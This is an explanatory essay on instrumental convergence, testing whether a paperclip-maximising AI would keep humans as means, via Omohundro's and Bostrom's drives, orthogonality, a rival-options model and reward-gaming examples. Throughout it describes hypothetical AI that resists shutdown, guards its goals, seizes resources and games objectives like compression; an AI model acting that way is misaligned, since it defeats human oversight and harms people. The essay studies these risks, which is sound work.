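# Instrumental convergence, and when an agent with one objective will serve other values as means

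## What is being claimed when a value is called useful to an agent

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will, if they are capable enough, adopt many of the same means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and improving their own abilities. It entered the discussion of artificial intelligence as a warning. People often respond with a more hopeful argument of the same kind, in which an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would keep humans alive because humans can make paperclips.

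The premise of that argument is true. Humans do make paperclips, and a world with people running wire-bending machines ends up with more of them than a world where nothing happens. But the conclusion follows only if keeping humans is the way the AI would choose to get paperclips, and not just one possible way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it would choose otherwise. In a statement that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered at Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky points out that people are made of atoms the machine could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive means forgoing those paperclips. Neither side disputes what the AI is after or what human workers can do, but they disagree about what else the AI could do with the same matter.

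### Ends, means and the single-objective optimiser

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something it wants because it leads to something else. For most people, a friend's company is terminal and the bus fare to the friend's house is instrumental. The same thing can be terminal for one agent and instrumental for another. *Instrumental convergence*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives curiosity as an example. Humans evolved to value finding things out for its own sake. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would look up a fact only if it expected the fact to lead to more paperclips.

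The *objective*, or U, is the one quantity that such an agent tries to make as large as possible. The *other good*, or V, is anything people value that is not part of U, such as human welfare, truth, or beauty. An *instrumental link* is the claim that serving V is a means to U. For example, the claim that an AI would keep humans alive because humans make paperclips links human survival (V) to the number of paperclips (U).

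A *policy* is a complete plan of action, covering what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. "Build a factory, hire a thousand people, and automate when wages rise" is a sketch of one. The *option set*, written Π, is the set of all policies open to the agent, including the ones nobody has thought to mention. A *single-objective optimiser* picks whichever policy in the option set it expects to yield the most U, and cares about nothing else:

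$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

In words: for each policy π, estimate how much U would result on average if the agent followed it, then take the policy with the highest estimate. V does not appear in the formula. If one policy promises a million paperclips and leaves a city standing, and another promises a million and one and flattens it, the optimiser takes the second. It has no grudge against the city. The city has a weight of zero in its reckoning, and one paperclip outweighs zero. (Words such as "wants" and "prefers", applied to an agent of this kind, are shorthand for which policy comes out on top. They imply nothing about feelings.)

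The standard example is the *paperclip maximiser*. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky gives it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Here the number is proportional to how many paperclips exist and how many seconds each one lasts. The trillionth paperclip therefore counts for as much as the first, and the agent never has enough. Under this definition, the agent does not have to be all-knowing. It only has to always prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

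### Could anything clever have so stupid a goal?

The *orthogonality thesis* denies the common view that a mind able to outthink humanity would surely notice that paperclips are not worth the trouble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which states that intelligence and final goals are independent axes along which possible agents can vary, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". His examples include an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates the digits of pi for ever.

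His claim depends largely on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A thought experiment in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* shows why that skill can serve any end. Suppose an alien came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip that humans made. Humans could readily work out how to make a great many. They could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and search for a better plan, without caring about paperclips. If people can do this planning for money, it is hard to see why a machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could not do it too.

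*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It compares the clever paperclip maximiser to a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks false. Such a being is imaginable, but we should still expect an AI that reasons well in general to get evolution right. The essay argues that if there are moral facts, a general reasoner should find those too. Bostrom had already considered a similar possibility. He argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, an agent could be superb at planning while lacking whatever further faculty it takes to grasp them. His argument defends the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximiser but does little to show that one is likely.

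*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on the subject often blur the difference between possibility and probability. Its example is Stuart Armstrong, an early defender of the thesis, who moves from "such agents can exist" to wording that reads more naturally as a claim about how probable they are. Possibility is enough for judging the paperclip argument, which assumes an agent that cares only about paperclips and is about what that agent would do with humans. Someone who objects that no such agent will ever exist may be right, but the objection doesn't address what the agent would do.

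### Instrumental convergence, as Omohundro and Bostrom put it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that we can predict some of what an unfamiliar AI would do, even if its goals could be anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

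Omohundro's standing example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of the talk that went with the paper, derives the drives from the robot's goal. The robot will try to improve itself, since a better algorithm means better chess for the rest of its existence. It will try to get clear about its goals, so that later versions of itself keep serving them. It will try to make its preferences consistent, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles and use up its resources. It will guard its utility function against change, because a robot altered to like checkers as well plays less chess. It will resist being switched off, since it can't play chess while it is off. And it will acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal, without caring whom it hurts. In a later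 restatement, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a drive to use every joule and atom it already has efficiently.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions in 2008. One, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that deliberately adds a desire for revenge to its own utility function and lets its rivals see it, because the threat deters them. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's argument as a forecast, raises a broader objection. If AIs could have any motivation that a human can have, then humans should show the drives too, and mostly they don't. Humans are not maximisers of expected utility, and they seldom work at becoming more rational. Extending Omohundro's claim from a perfect chess maximiser to AIs in general therefore needs more assumptions than he supplied, though the objection doesn't affect the claim about the chess maximiser itself.

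Bostrom words his version more cautiously. He argues in his *instrumental convergence thesis* that attaining any of several instrumental values, of which he lists five, would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realized for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
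- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is likelier to serve its present goals later if it still has them later. Bostrom thinks this more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and lose nothing when one copy goes.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning tends to mean better decisions, although an agent with reliable expert advice on hand may have little need of its own expertise.
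- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants, if the gain exceeds the cost of developing it.
- **Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose. Even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check, and check again, that it really has made 32.

*Instrumental Convergence* illustrates the general idea with an everyday example: drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them stop for fuel. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence.

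Arbital's definition is stricter than Bostrom's. A kind of policy, X, is a *convergent instrumental strategy* if, for most objectives, the *best* policy belongs to X. Arbital considers four agents: one maximises paperclips, one maximises diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxies. Their plans would differ in nearly every detail, but all four would presumably move matter and energy about efficiently.

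To give "most objectives" a meaning, the same page imagines taking every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keeping those that could work as tractable utility functions, and calling X convergent if at least 90% of them seem to have their best findable policy in X. Nobody has run that count. The page itself calls the threshold arbitrary, and the verdict rests on informed intuition. (Later researchers tried to prove theorems about power-seeking, and critics dispute how much those theorems establish.)

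Bostrom asks whether a thing raises an agent's chance of success, while Arbital's test is whether the agent's best plan includes it. Human labour could easily raise the chance of success without being part of the best plan.

### Why a means needs no drive of its own

Omohundro's word "drive" is misleading. Bostrom objects that it suggests an inner urge that a person can resist with willpower. He points out that nobody would say the typical human has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing one is useful for many human goals.

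Arbital illustrates the point with plane tickets. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to infer, from the fact that nobody boards without a ticket, that everyone on board enjoys buying tickets and would probably buy another if offered one. Passengers don't need an urge to buy tickets, least of all one that operates regardless of whether there is a trip to take.

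In terms of the optimiser's formula, a claim of convergence means that for most U the winning policy π* lies in X, not that U contains a term for X. A paperclip maximiser with no term for "resources" will still gather iron, because plans that gather iron yield more expected paperclips. Adding such a term might even reduce its output, since the agent could hoard iron instead of making clips from it. Similarly, in an example from Scientific American, a robot instructed only to fetch the coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even though no one gave it a desire to survive.

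This weakens the hopeful arguments as much as it supports the frightening ones. An agent sticks to a means only as long as it is the best means. A chess program usually protects its pawns, and an onlooker could easily conclude that it is fond of them, but it will sacrifice one when that is the move most likely to lead to checkmate. Bostrom applies the same point to people. He says one might arrange things so that promoting human welfare really is the best way for an AI to get more digits of pi. If the AI later expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its values would not have changed, because human welfare was never among them.

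### If resources, why not kindness?

If almost any goal is supposed to lead an agent to acquire resources, why would it not also lead to kindness, trade or honesty? These are useful too. Honest people find partners, people who trade grow richer than those who don't, and people often return a kindness with a greater one.

The literature on convergence gives some reason to hope that agents will find cooperation useful. Omohundro lists trade first among the ways a system might get what others own, though he also lists manipulation, theft and murder. Bostrom observes that an agent can miss good deals if its partners don't trust it, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has. A chess robot whose reasoning leads it to rob banks might, if it were better informed, decide to pay its debts instead.

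The standard negative answer comes from another Arbital page, *You can't get more paperclips that way*. Whether that answer is right depends on the good and the situation, so each case needs a test, with the steps in the following order.

1. Write the claim as a comparison. Name the objective, the other good and the policy that is meant to serve both, then name the *baseline*, which is whatever that policy has to beat. People often leave the baseline unstated, and it often turns out to be "doing nothing".
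2. Search for a *third option*: a policy missing from the original comparison that yields more of the objective without serving the other good.
3. Keep searching after a welcome answer turns up. Most people would like the paperclip maximiser to need them, and that is a reason to distrust the moment at which the search feels finished.
4. If the link survives, work out how much of the other good the objective pays for. An AI that needs a few technicians has not thereby acquired a reason to keep eight billion people.
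5. Try the steps on the strongest candidates. Trade comes first, then the arguments from threats, promises and the agent's own uncertainty.
6. Turn the same steps on the claim that almost any goal leads to power and resources, which deserves no gentler treatment for being the gloomy one.
7. Check whether the real AI system under discussion has a single objective at all.

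## State the claim as a comparison with the best alternative

Someone who says that humans would be useful to a paperclip maximiser could mean any of four things:

- Employing humans yields more paperclips than doing nothing.
- Employing humans is a good way to make paperclips, perhaps one of several.
- Employing humans is the best way. Some particular plan that employs them yields more paperclips than any other plan.
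- Every best plan employs humans. If several plans tie for the most paperclips, all of them do.

The everyday word "useful" covers all four, so it is easy to prove a weak claim and carry on as though one had proved a strong one. Employing humans could beat doing nothing, and even be a good way to make paperclips, on the very day the machine takes the last human apart. To predict that a single-objective optimiser will employ humans, we need to know either that a plan employing them comes top or that every plan at the top employs them. (The philosopher David Thorstad draws a similar line between what would help an agent's goal and what the agent will pursue.)

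When an agent is much cleverer than we are, we can't expect to work out its best plan in detail, so the claim about every best plan is usually the one to argue for. Arbital illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. You would have to be as good at chess as Deep Blue to predict its exact moves, but you could be confident that it would win without being any good at chess. Similarly, someone who could show that paperclip production always goes better with living humans would not need to know what the factories look like.

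### The winning policy has to serve V

Divide the option set Π into the policies that serve V, written Π_V, and all the others. The instrumental link holds only if the policy that the optimiser chooses is one of those that serve V:

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \in \Pi_V$$

Where several policies tie, all of them have to be in Π_V. An equivalent way to put it is to find the best policy that serves V, find the best policy that doesn't, and subtract:

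$$\Delta = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_V} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \;-\; \max_{\pi \notin \Pi_V} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

The agent will serve V if Δ is positive and won't if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero, whether it serves V depends on how it breaks ties. Doing nothing is also a policy in Π, and usually a poor one.

An instrumental argument is a claim about which actions best achieve a goal, not an attempt to change the machine's mind. Arbital illustrates this by imagining a time machine that emits whatever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most future paperclips, with nobody inside to persuade.

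Arbital has an example of the mistake. You want to get to San Francisco, and I offer to sell you a plane ticket for $20,000 while somebody else is selling one for $400. My ticket would get you there, but you would do better to buy the cheaper one.

Suppose being in San Francisco is worth $25,000 to you. Compared with staying at home, my ticket leaves you $5,000 better off and the other ticket leaves you $24,600 better off. I can truthfully tell you that my ticket is better than staying at home, but Δ for buying it is $5,000 minus $24,600, or −$19,600. If the trip were worth $1 million to you, my ticket would beat staying at home by $980,000, and Δ would still be −$19,600. Wanting the end more increases a poor means' advantage over doing nothing, but it doesn't bring you any closer to choosing that means.

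The ticket's price matters only because you have other uses for the money. A traveller who cared only about being in San Francisco would have no reason to prefer the cheap ticket. A paperclip maximiser always has a reason to save resources, because it can turn whatever it saves into more paperclips. It will therefore use matter and energy to keep humans only if this produces more paperclips than the same matter and energy would produce elsewhere.

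"Buy a ticket from me" is worse than some alternative, but "buy a ticket from somebody" might well not be. Arbital draws the same contrast between acquiring resources and acquiring them by mining with pickaxes. A broad strategy includes so many policies that the best of them is hard to beat with a policy outside it, while a narrow strategy usually has a better alternative. But broad claims may protect very little, which is a problem for hopeful arguments. Perhaps every best plan for paperclips uses intelligent labour, but it doesn't follow that any of the labour is human.

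A narrow strategy can still be informative because it sets a minimum for other policies to beat. In Arbital's illustration, an unopposed paperclip maximiser could spread as far as possible, turn all the matter it reached into paperclips, and end up with 10⁵⁵ of them. It may find a better policy, but we shouldn't expect it to follow any other policy, including one that spares humanity, unless that policy looks likely to yield more than 10⁵⁵ paperclips. A proposed link is therefore much easier to refute than to establish. One rival that yields more than any known V-serving policy is enough to reject the link, at least until somebody finds a better V-serving policy. We don't have to believe the agent would actually choose that rival.

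### Better than what?

Philosophers trying to define a means have faced the problem of choosing a baseline. According to *Ends to Means* (Bedke 2017), an action is a means to an end if it makes the end more probable, but this definition needs an alternative to compare the action with. In Bedke's example, somebody who wants to finish a paper can stay at home, go to the park or go to the movies. In one version, the chances of finishing are 0.74, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Going to the park therefore raises the chance of finishing compared with going to the movies, but lowers it compared with staying at home.

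| Action | Chance of finishing | Against the worst option | Against the average of the other two | Against the best of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.74 | +0.49 | +0.365 | +0.24 |
| Go to the park | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.005 | −0.24 |
| Go to the movies | 0.25 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.49 |

Bedke rejects the average as a baseline because a small change in one alternative can determine whether another counts as a means. If the chance of finishing at home were 0.75 instead of 0.74, the average of the park's two rivals would be exactly 0.5, and going to the park would no longer be a means, even though nothing about the park had changed. He also rejects the status quo, because someone already doing the best thing possible would not be taking a means by continuing to do it. A baseline of zero has the opposite fault, because it makes even the worst available action a means if it has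 some chance of success. He settles on the worst available action as the baseline, with zero a close second.

The right-hand column is the one to use for predicting what someone who cared only about the paper would do, because it is the only column with a single plus sign, and that sign is next to the action the person would take. Measuring every option from the same fixed point, such as doing nothing or doing the worst, subtracts the same amount from each and doesn't change their order. So knowing that an option is better than nothing, even by a wide margin, tells us little about which one the person would choose. The right-hand column doesn't suit Bedke's purpose, though, because going to the park is still a means to finishing the paper even if the desk at home is better.

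### Necessary means and merely sufficient ones

A means is *necessary* if the end won't come about without it, and *sufficient* if it will bring the end about, though something else might too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a job in Alaska that you ought to take. You could get there by plane or by free passage on a merchant ship, but the flight costs more than the job pays, so presumably you ought not to fly. Intending to go to Alaska while refusing to fly is inconsistent only if you believe that flying is the only way to get there, since otherwise you may be planning to go by sea.

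A paperclip optimiser can likewise turn down human labour without failing to pursue its objective, as long as it has a better way to make paperclips.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reason for an end gives you any reason to take an inferior means to it. Joseph Raz thinks it often does. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he says that an undefeated reason to do something is a reason to follow "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would make it possible. If he has reason to be in Oxford, he has reason to drive, take the train, take the bus, or beg a lift from a friend. These reasons can differ in strength, since each plan has its own drawbacks and side benefits. A reason to follow a plan gives only a conditional reason to take the steps within it, so he has reason to fill the car with petrol only if he has decided to drive. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser has reason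 to feed its workers if it is following a plan that uses workers, but this doesn't show that it will follow such a plan.

Niko Kolodny's view is more permissive still. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, quotes him as holding that someone who wants to get rich has some reason to buy a lottery ticket, because there is at least some chance of winning a lot of money that way. Stegenga objects that a positive chance comes too cheap. After a great deal of whiskey and a bar fight you would still have a good chance of living past midnight, but nobody would call the fight a means to it. Kolodny can answer that a means must also help to bring the end about, which Stegenga finds too obscure to be of much use. Stegenga would instead compare how common an action is among people who achieve the end and among people who don't. On his invented figures, 0.1% of the rich bought a lottery ticket against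 30% of everyone else, so wanting to be rich gives you no reason to buy one. (The 0.1% is the share who got rich by winning, however. Rich people who bought losing tickets belong in the count as well.)

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, argue that permissive views of this kind create far too many reasons. Suppose a president has a mild headache, which a pill would cure. Launching a nuclear missile that killed the president and hundreds of thousands of other people would also end the headache. Defenders of the permissive view say that the headache does give the president a reason to launch the missile, and that this sounds absurd only because we don't normally mention reasons that others so heavily outweigh. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that we readily mention such reasons. The case for saving a thousand valuable paintings massively outweighs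 the case for saving one other, but it isn't odd to say that we have a reason to save the one.

They think the extra reasons are unnecessary. On their account, a reason for an end gives you a reason to take *some* means to it, and also a reason to do anything that is a necessary part of every optimal means. The second half is very nearly the claim that every best plan serves V.

We can predict an optimiser's behaviour without settling whether an agent has a reason to take an inferior means. In another of Kiesewetter and Gertken's examples, you can get to a rescue on a distant island quickly by boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours. You will take the boat whether or not you also have a reason to swim. Swimming becomes relevant if there is no boat. Showing that V is a good means to U therefore helps predict what the agent will do when we can also show that better means are unavailable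 to it, which needs separate evidence.

For an agent with objective U to serve another value V as a means, V has to be necessary for getting the most expected U, not just for one especially good outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a relevant case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can't do so without accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he very probably won't write the review, so it is doubtful whether he should accept. Similarly, suppose an agent that wants paperclips needs human help to make a discovery that would yield 10⁵⁶ of them, and the attempt has a 1% chance of working and yields nothing if it fails. The expected yield is 10⁵⁴, so an agent that can count on 10⁵⁵ without humans will not pursue the discovery, even though humans are necessary for it.

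In the other case, a doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the pain. If the doctor also gave Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug that also relieves the pain. Drug 2 would then be among the causes of the relief, but the patient would have been just as comfortable without it. People on a paperclip production line could be like Drug 2. They might handle every paperclip, yet the total might be no higher than if machines had done their work.

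### How rivals wear down a head start

A V-serving policy often looks much better than any one rival we can think of. But when there are many rivals, this gives little assurance that the agent will serve V, as a small model shows.

Suppose one option serves V and n options don't. The agent sees each option's yield and takes the highest, but we can't predict the yields exactly. On average, the V-serving option yields d units more than each of the others. Each yield varies independently around its average, following a Gumbel distribution of scale 1. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side and a standard deviation of about 1.28. We use it because it lets us calculate exactly how likely the agent is to choose the V-serving option.

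If a rival's average is set so that its chance of yielding no more than y is exp(−e^(−y)), then the chance that all n rivals yield no more than y is exp(−n e^(−y)). Multiply this by the probability density of the V-serving option's yielding y, and add up over all values of y:

$$P(V\text{ option is best}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{d-y}\, e^{-e^{d-y}}\, e^{-n e^{-y}}\, dy$$

Substituting t for e^(−y) makes this easy to solve:

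$$P = e^{d} \int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-(e^{d}+n)t}\, dt = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n}$$

The result is the same as in a raffle where each rival holds one ticket and the V-serving option holds e^d tickets. A head start of d = 3, which is more than two standard deviations, gives that option about 20 tickets.

| Rivals (n) | Chance that the V-serving option is best, for d = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 67% |
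| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The V-serving option beats any given rival 95% of the time. Someone who compared it with a thousand rivals one by one would see it win nearly every comparison and might predict that the agent takes it, but the agent would very likely take one of the rivals. To have an even chance against all thousand, the V-serving option would need a head start of about 6.9 instead of 3.

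The model also gives us reason to be cautious about what we infer from weaker agents, because an agent can compare V only with the alternatives it finds. If it considers ten, it will probably serve V. If a better search later turns up a thousand, it probably won't, even though its objective and the usefulness of V haven't changed.

These percentages depend on the shape of the noise and on the yields being independent, so they are not estimates about real AI systems. With normally distributed noise of the same standard deviation, very high yields are rarer, and the V-serving option's chance against a thousand rivals is roughly 20% instead of 2%. If the thousand rivals are plans that differ only in the colour of the factory, they will succeed or fail together and should count as one rival, which raises the chance back to 95%.

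The model is misleading in a more serious way if the V-serving options multiply along with their rivals. With m of them, each with the same head start, the chance that one of them is best becomes

$$P = \frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d}+n}$$

If fifty options serve V and a thousand rivals don't, there is about an even chance that the best option serves V. If a better search increases both numbers in proportion, that chance stays the same. It falls only if the number of rivals grows proportionally faster. That seems likely for human labour, since most ways of arranging matter include no people. It is far less obvious for a broad good such as accurate knowledge of the world, which many different plans might use.

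Unlike Gumbel yields, some real yields have an upper limit. A chess program that has found a forced checkmate can't find anything better than winning, so if that checkmate happens to spare a pawn, searching a thousand more lines of play will at best find equally good wins. But an upper limit doesn't always end the search. Arbital describes an agent that wants to keep a button pressed. Its probability of success can't exceed 1, but it might still use up another star to raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999.

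Finally, V may be strictly necessary, meaning that no policy yields any U without it. Every alternative then yields zero, however many there are, so the agent serves V as long as some policy that serves V has a positive expected yield. Anyone arguing for this kind of link has to explain why a substitute is impossible, since one may exist that nobody has thought of.

### A template

A claim about usefulness is ready for testing when it fits this sentence:

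> In [situation], [agent] is trying to get as much [U] as possible. The best policy in [option set] that serves [V] yields more [U] than [the best policy that doesn't], because [reason].

| Blank | What to write | The $20,000 ticket | Humans as paperclip workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Who is choosing, and in what situation | A traveller who can buy from any seller | A paperclip maximiser that nobody can stop |
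| Objective | U, in units one could count | Dollars' worth of benefit, less the fare | Expected paperclips |
| Option set | Everything the agent could do, mentioned or not | Both tickets, and staying at home | Every use of the matter and energy within reach |
| Baseline | The best policy that doesn't serve V | The $400 ticket | The best policy without humans |
| Claimed link | Why every best policy serves V | "My ticket will get you there" | "Humans can make paperclips" |

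The agent's own objective goes in the second row, even if most other agents would want something else. In Arbital's example, an oak tree matters a great deal to you, so you won't cut it down for the wood, even though doing so would serve most of the goals you might have had.

The description of the agent's options should include anything that limits them, along with evidence that the limit will hold. It is a strong assumption that nobody can stop the agent, and a machine that depends on human electricians has fewer options than one that doesn't. If an argument for keeping humans relies on that dependence, the template makes this explicit, so we can ask how long the dependence will last.

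We can fill in every row for the ticket, and the link fails by $19,600. We can't yet calculate Δ for the argument for human workers because it lacks a description of the best policy without humans.

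## Search for a third option

Someone arguing that an AI would keep humans has usually compared only a few policies. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this goes wrong. A programmer considers a set of policies, Π_N, and works out that one of them, π₁, yields the most U. Since π₁ would also be good for people, the programmer concludes that an AI that maximises U would be a good thing to build. But the AI searches a larger set, Π_M, which contains π₁ and also a policy that the programmer never considered, π₀:

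$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_1 \qquad \underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_0 \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

In words, π₁ is the best policy the programmer thought of, π₀ is the best one the AI can find, and π₀ is much worse for people. For example, a programmer might ask for smiles, expecting the AI to make people happy, but the AI could get far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

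Here π₀ is the third option. These steps help to find one:

1. Name the function that V performs for U. "Humans are useful" is too vague, but "humans bend wire" will do.
2. List other ways to supply that function, including ones that seem ugly, strange or pointless.
3. Ask what else the agent could make from the matter, energy and time that V uses. It may do better by giving up the function altogether.
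4. Remove the parts of the proposal that serve only V, one at a time, and see whether U falls.

### Keeping people for their experience

Arbital describes a hypothetical argument that a paperclip maximiser should keep humans because their varied experience of life might one day lead one of them to suggest a better way to make paperclips. Keeping humans would indeed produce some expected paperclips compared with doing nothing.

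The function here is to supply observations and ideas relevant to making paperclips. Arbital describes another way to supply them, which is to take human brains apart, archive the information, and then simulate a much wider variety of agents in a much wider variety of circumstances. The resources that keep people alive could run more of these simulations or be made directly into paperclips. As for the fourth step, most of what people do has no bearing on paperclips. Removing weddings, football and retirement would hardly change the supply of ideas about how to make them.

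Arbital's alternative requires technology that can read the contents of a brain and simulate people well enough that their discoveries work in the real world. Until an agent has that technology, it might do best to keep people and listen to them. But it would also have a reason to develop the technology if it expected more paperclips as a result.

### Symmetry, and what happens if humans really are needed

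*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses a more neutral example, an AI that cares about symmetry. One could argue that such an AI would never kill humans, because their left and right sides match and they make many car wheels.

Humans therefore serve the AI's objective in two ways, by being symmetrical objects and by making others. But a sphere has infinitely many planes of symmetry, while a human body has only one, and only on the outside, since the heart and liver are off centre. The AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and the rest of civilisation into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.

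But suppose the AI has an unusual idea of symmetry, under which the human body is the most symmetrical kind of object. The AI then needs humans, though they don't have to be the people alive now, or be free or healthy. It could clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer a more symmetrical one, and store the copies wherever storage takes the fewest resources.

We therefore have to keep searching for a third option after showing that the agent needs humans. Let V₁ be "there are humans" and V₂ be "the people alive now are free and healthy". Every policy that serves V₂ also serves V₁, but many policies serve V₁ without serving V₂. We can therefore prove that the best policy keeps humans in existence without knowing whether it leaves them free and healthy, which is usually what the person making the argument cares about.

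Egg farming shows the difference. Egg producers need hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs. But factory farms, whose managers cared mainly about the number of eggs, kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to produce eggs. Farmers also replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk.

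An agent with one objective would keep people free and healthy as a means to it only if they produced more from the same resources than people kept in any other way, not just more per person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barn holds either 10,000 caged hens that lay 300 eggs a year each or 2,000 free-range hens that lay 330. The free-range hens lay 10% more per bird, but the barn yields 660,000 eggs instead of 3 million. The free-range barn would yield more only if each of its hens laid more than five times as many eggs as a caged one.

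Some farms do treat hens better than this, partly because people who care about hens pressure them. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this pressure comes from a preference about the hens themselves, not from the demand for cheap eggs. An AI could have that kind of preference about humans, but an interest in symmetry wouldn't give it one.

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an online essay, uses farming to argue for the opposite conclusion. It describes a hypothetical AI whose only objective is to learn and grow, and which depends on humans for information, electricity and electronic components. Such an AI would protect humans from nuclear war and engineered viruses to protect itself, much as farmers breed and feed animals they might otherwise have hunted to extinction. The comparison gives some support to V₁, since chickens are numerous, but it counts against V₂. One reader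 replied that farmers sometimes starve battery hens near the end of their lives to get more eggs. The same reader imagined an AI breeding humans who were clever enough to repair it but not clever enough to fight it.

The essay's strongest point is that an AI has a reason to keep people alive and working while it can't keep its power stations running without them. That reason lasts until machines can do the work. Cattle may be in a similar position. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows, and if they learn to do it cheaply, there will be far fewer cows.

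### Schmidhuber's hope about simplicity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped to develop recurrent neural networks, has proposed an objective that might seem more likely than symmetry to favour humans. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he suggests that intelligent agents "function or should function" by storing their observations and finding better ways to compress them. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which one can recover the data. For example, one can describe the left half of a symmetrical face and add that the right half is its mirror image. Similarly, a scientific law can replace a long table of measurements.

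At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed the gain in compression over time as the best and most moral objective for an AI, and he expected an AI with that objective to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested a third option, in which the AI builds devices that encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s and later reveal the key.

To see why this scores so well, suppose that a device encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks random, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can replace its record with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million 1s. If the instruction takes c bits, the gain is

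$$1{,}000{,}000 - 256 - c \ \text{bits}$$

If c is a few thousand, the AI has saved over 99% of the storage in one step. It can then do the same with another key. If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI's Perspective* suggests that a scheme like this could satisfy the AI's objective thousands or millions of times more often per second than conversations with living humans. The scheme produces no art and teaches nobody about the universe, but that doesn't reduce the gain in compression.

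One could amend the objective to exclude encrypted streams. According to Arbital, the next-best option will then often be something similar that the amendment doesn't cover. The underlying idea is still current. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines interestingness as a guide to where future compression gains will come from. By that standard, a device about to reveal its key would seem very interesting.

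According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Schmidhuber thinks that AIs will by default be fascinated by humans and protective of them. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he made the weaker claim that AIs will be very interested in humans only "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation". In the long run, he expected them to be much more interested in each other and to move out into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs, like anybody else, will lose interest in things they understand. If an AI values humans only as something to understand, it will therefore stop valuing them once it understands them.

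Schmidhuber's confidence that AIs won't exterminate us therefore depends less on our being useful than on our not being in the way. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs and yet there are still lots of frogs. This argument requires a separate comparison between using only the rest of the solar system and using the Earth too. A single-objective optimiser would use the Earth too unless taking it would hinder its objective more than having it would help. Schmidhuber also acknowledged in the interview that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

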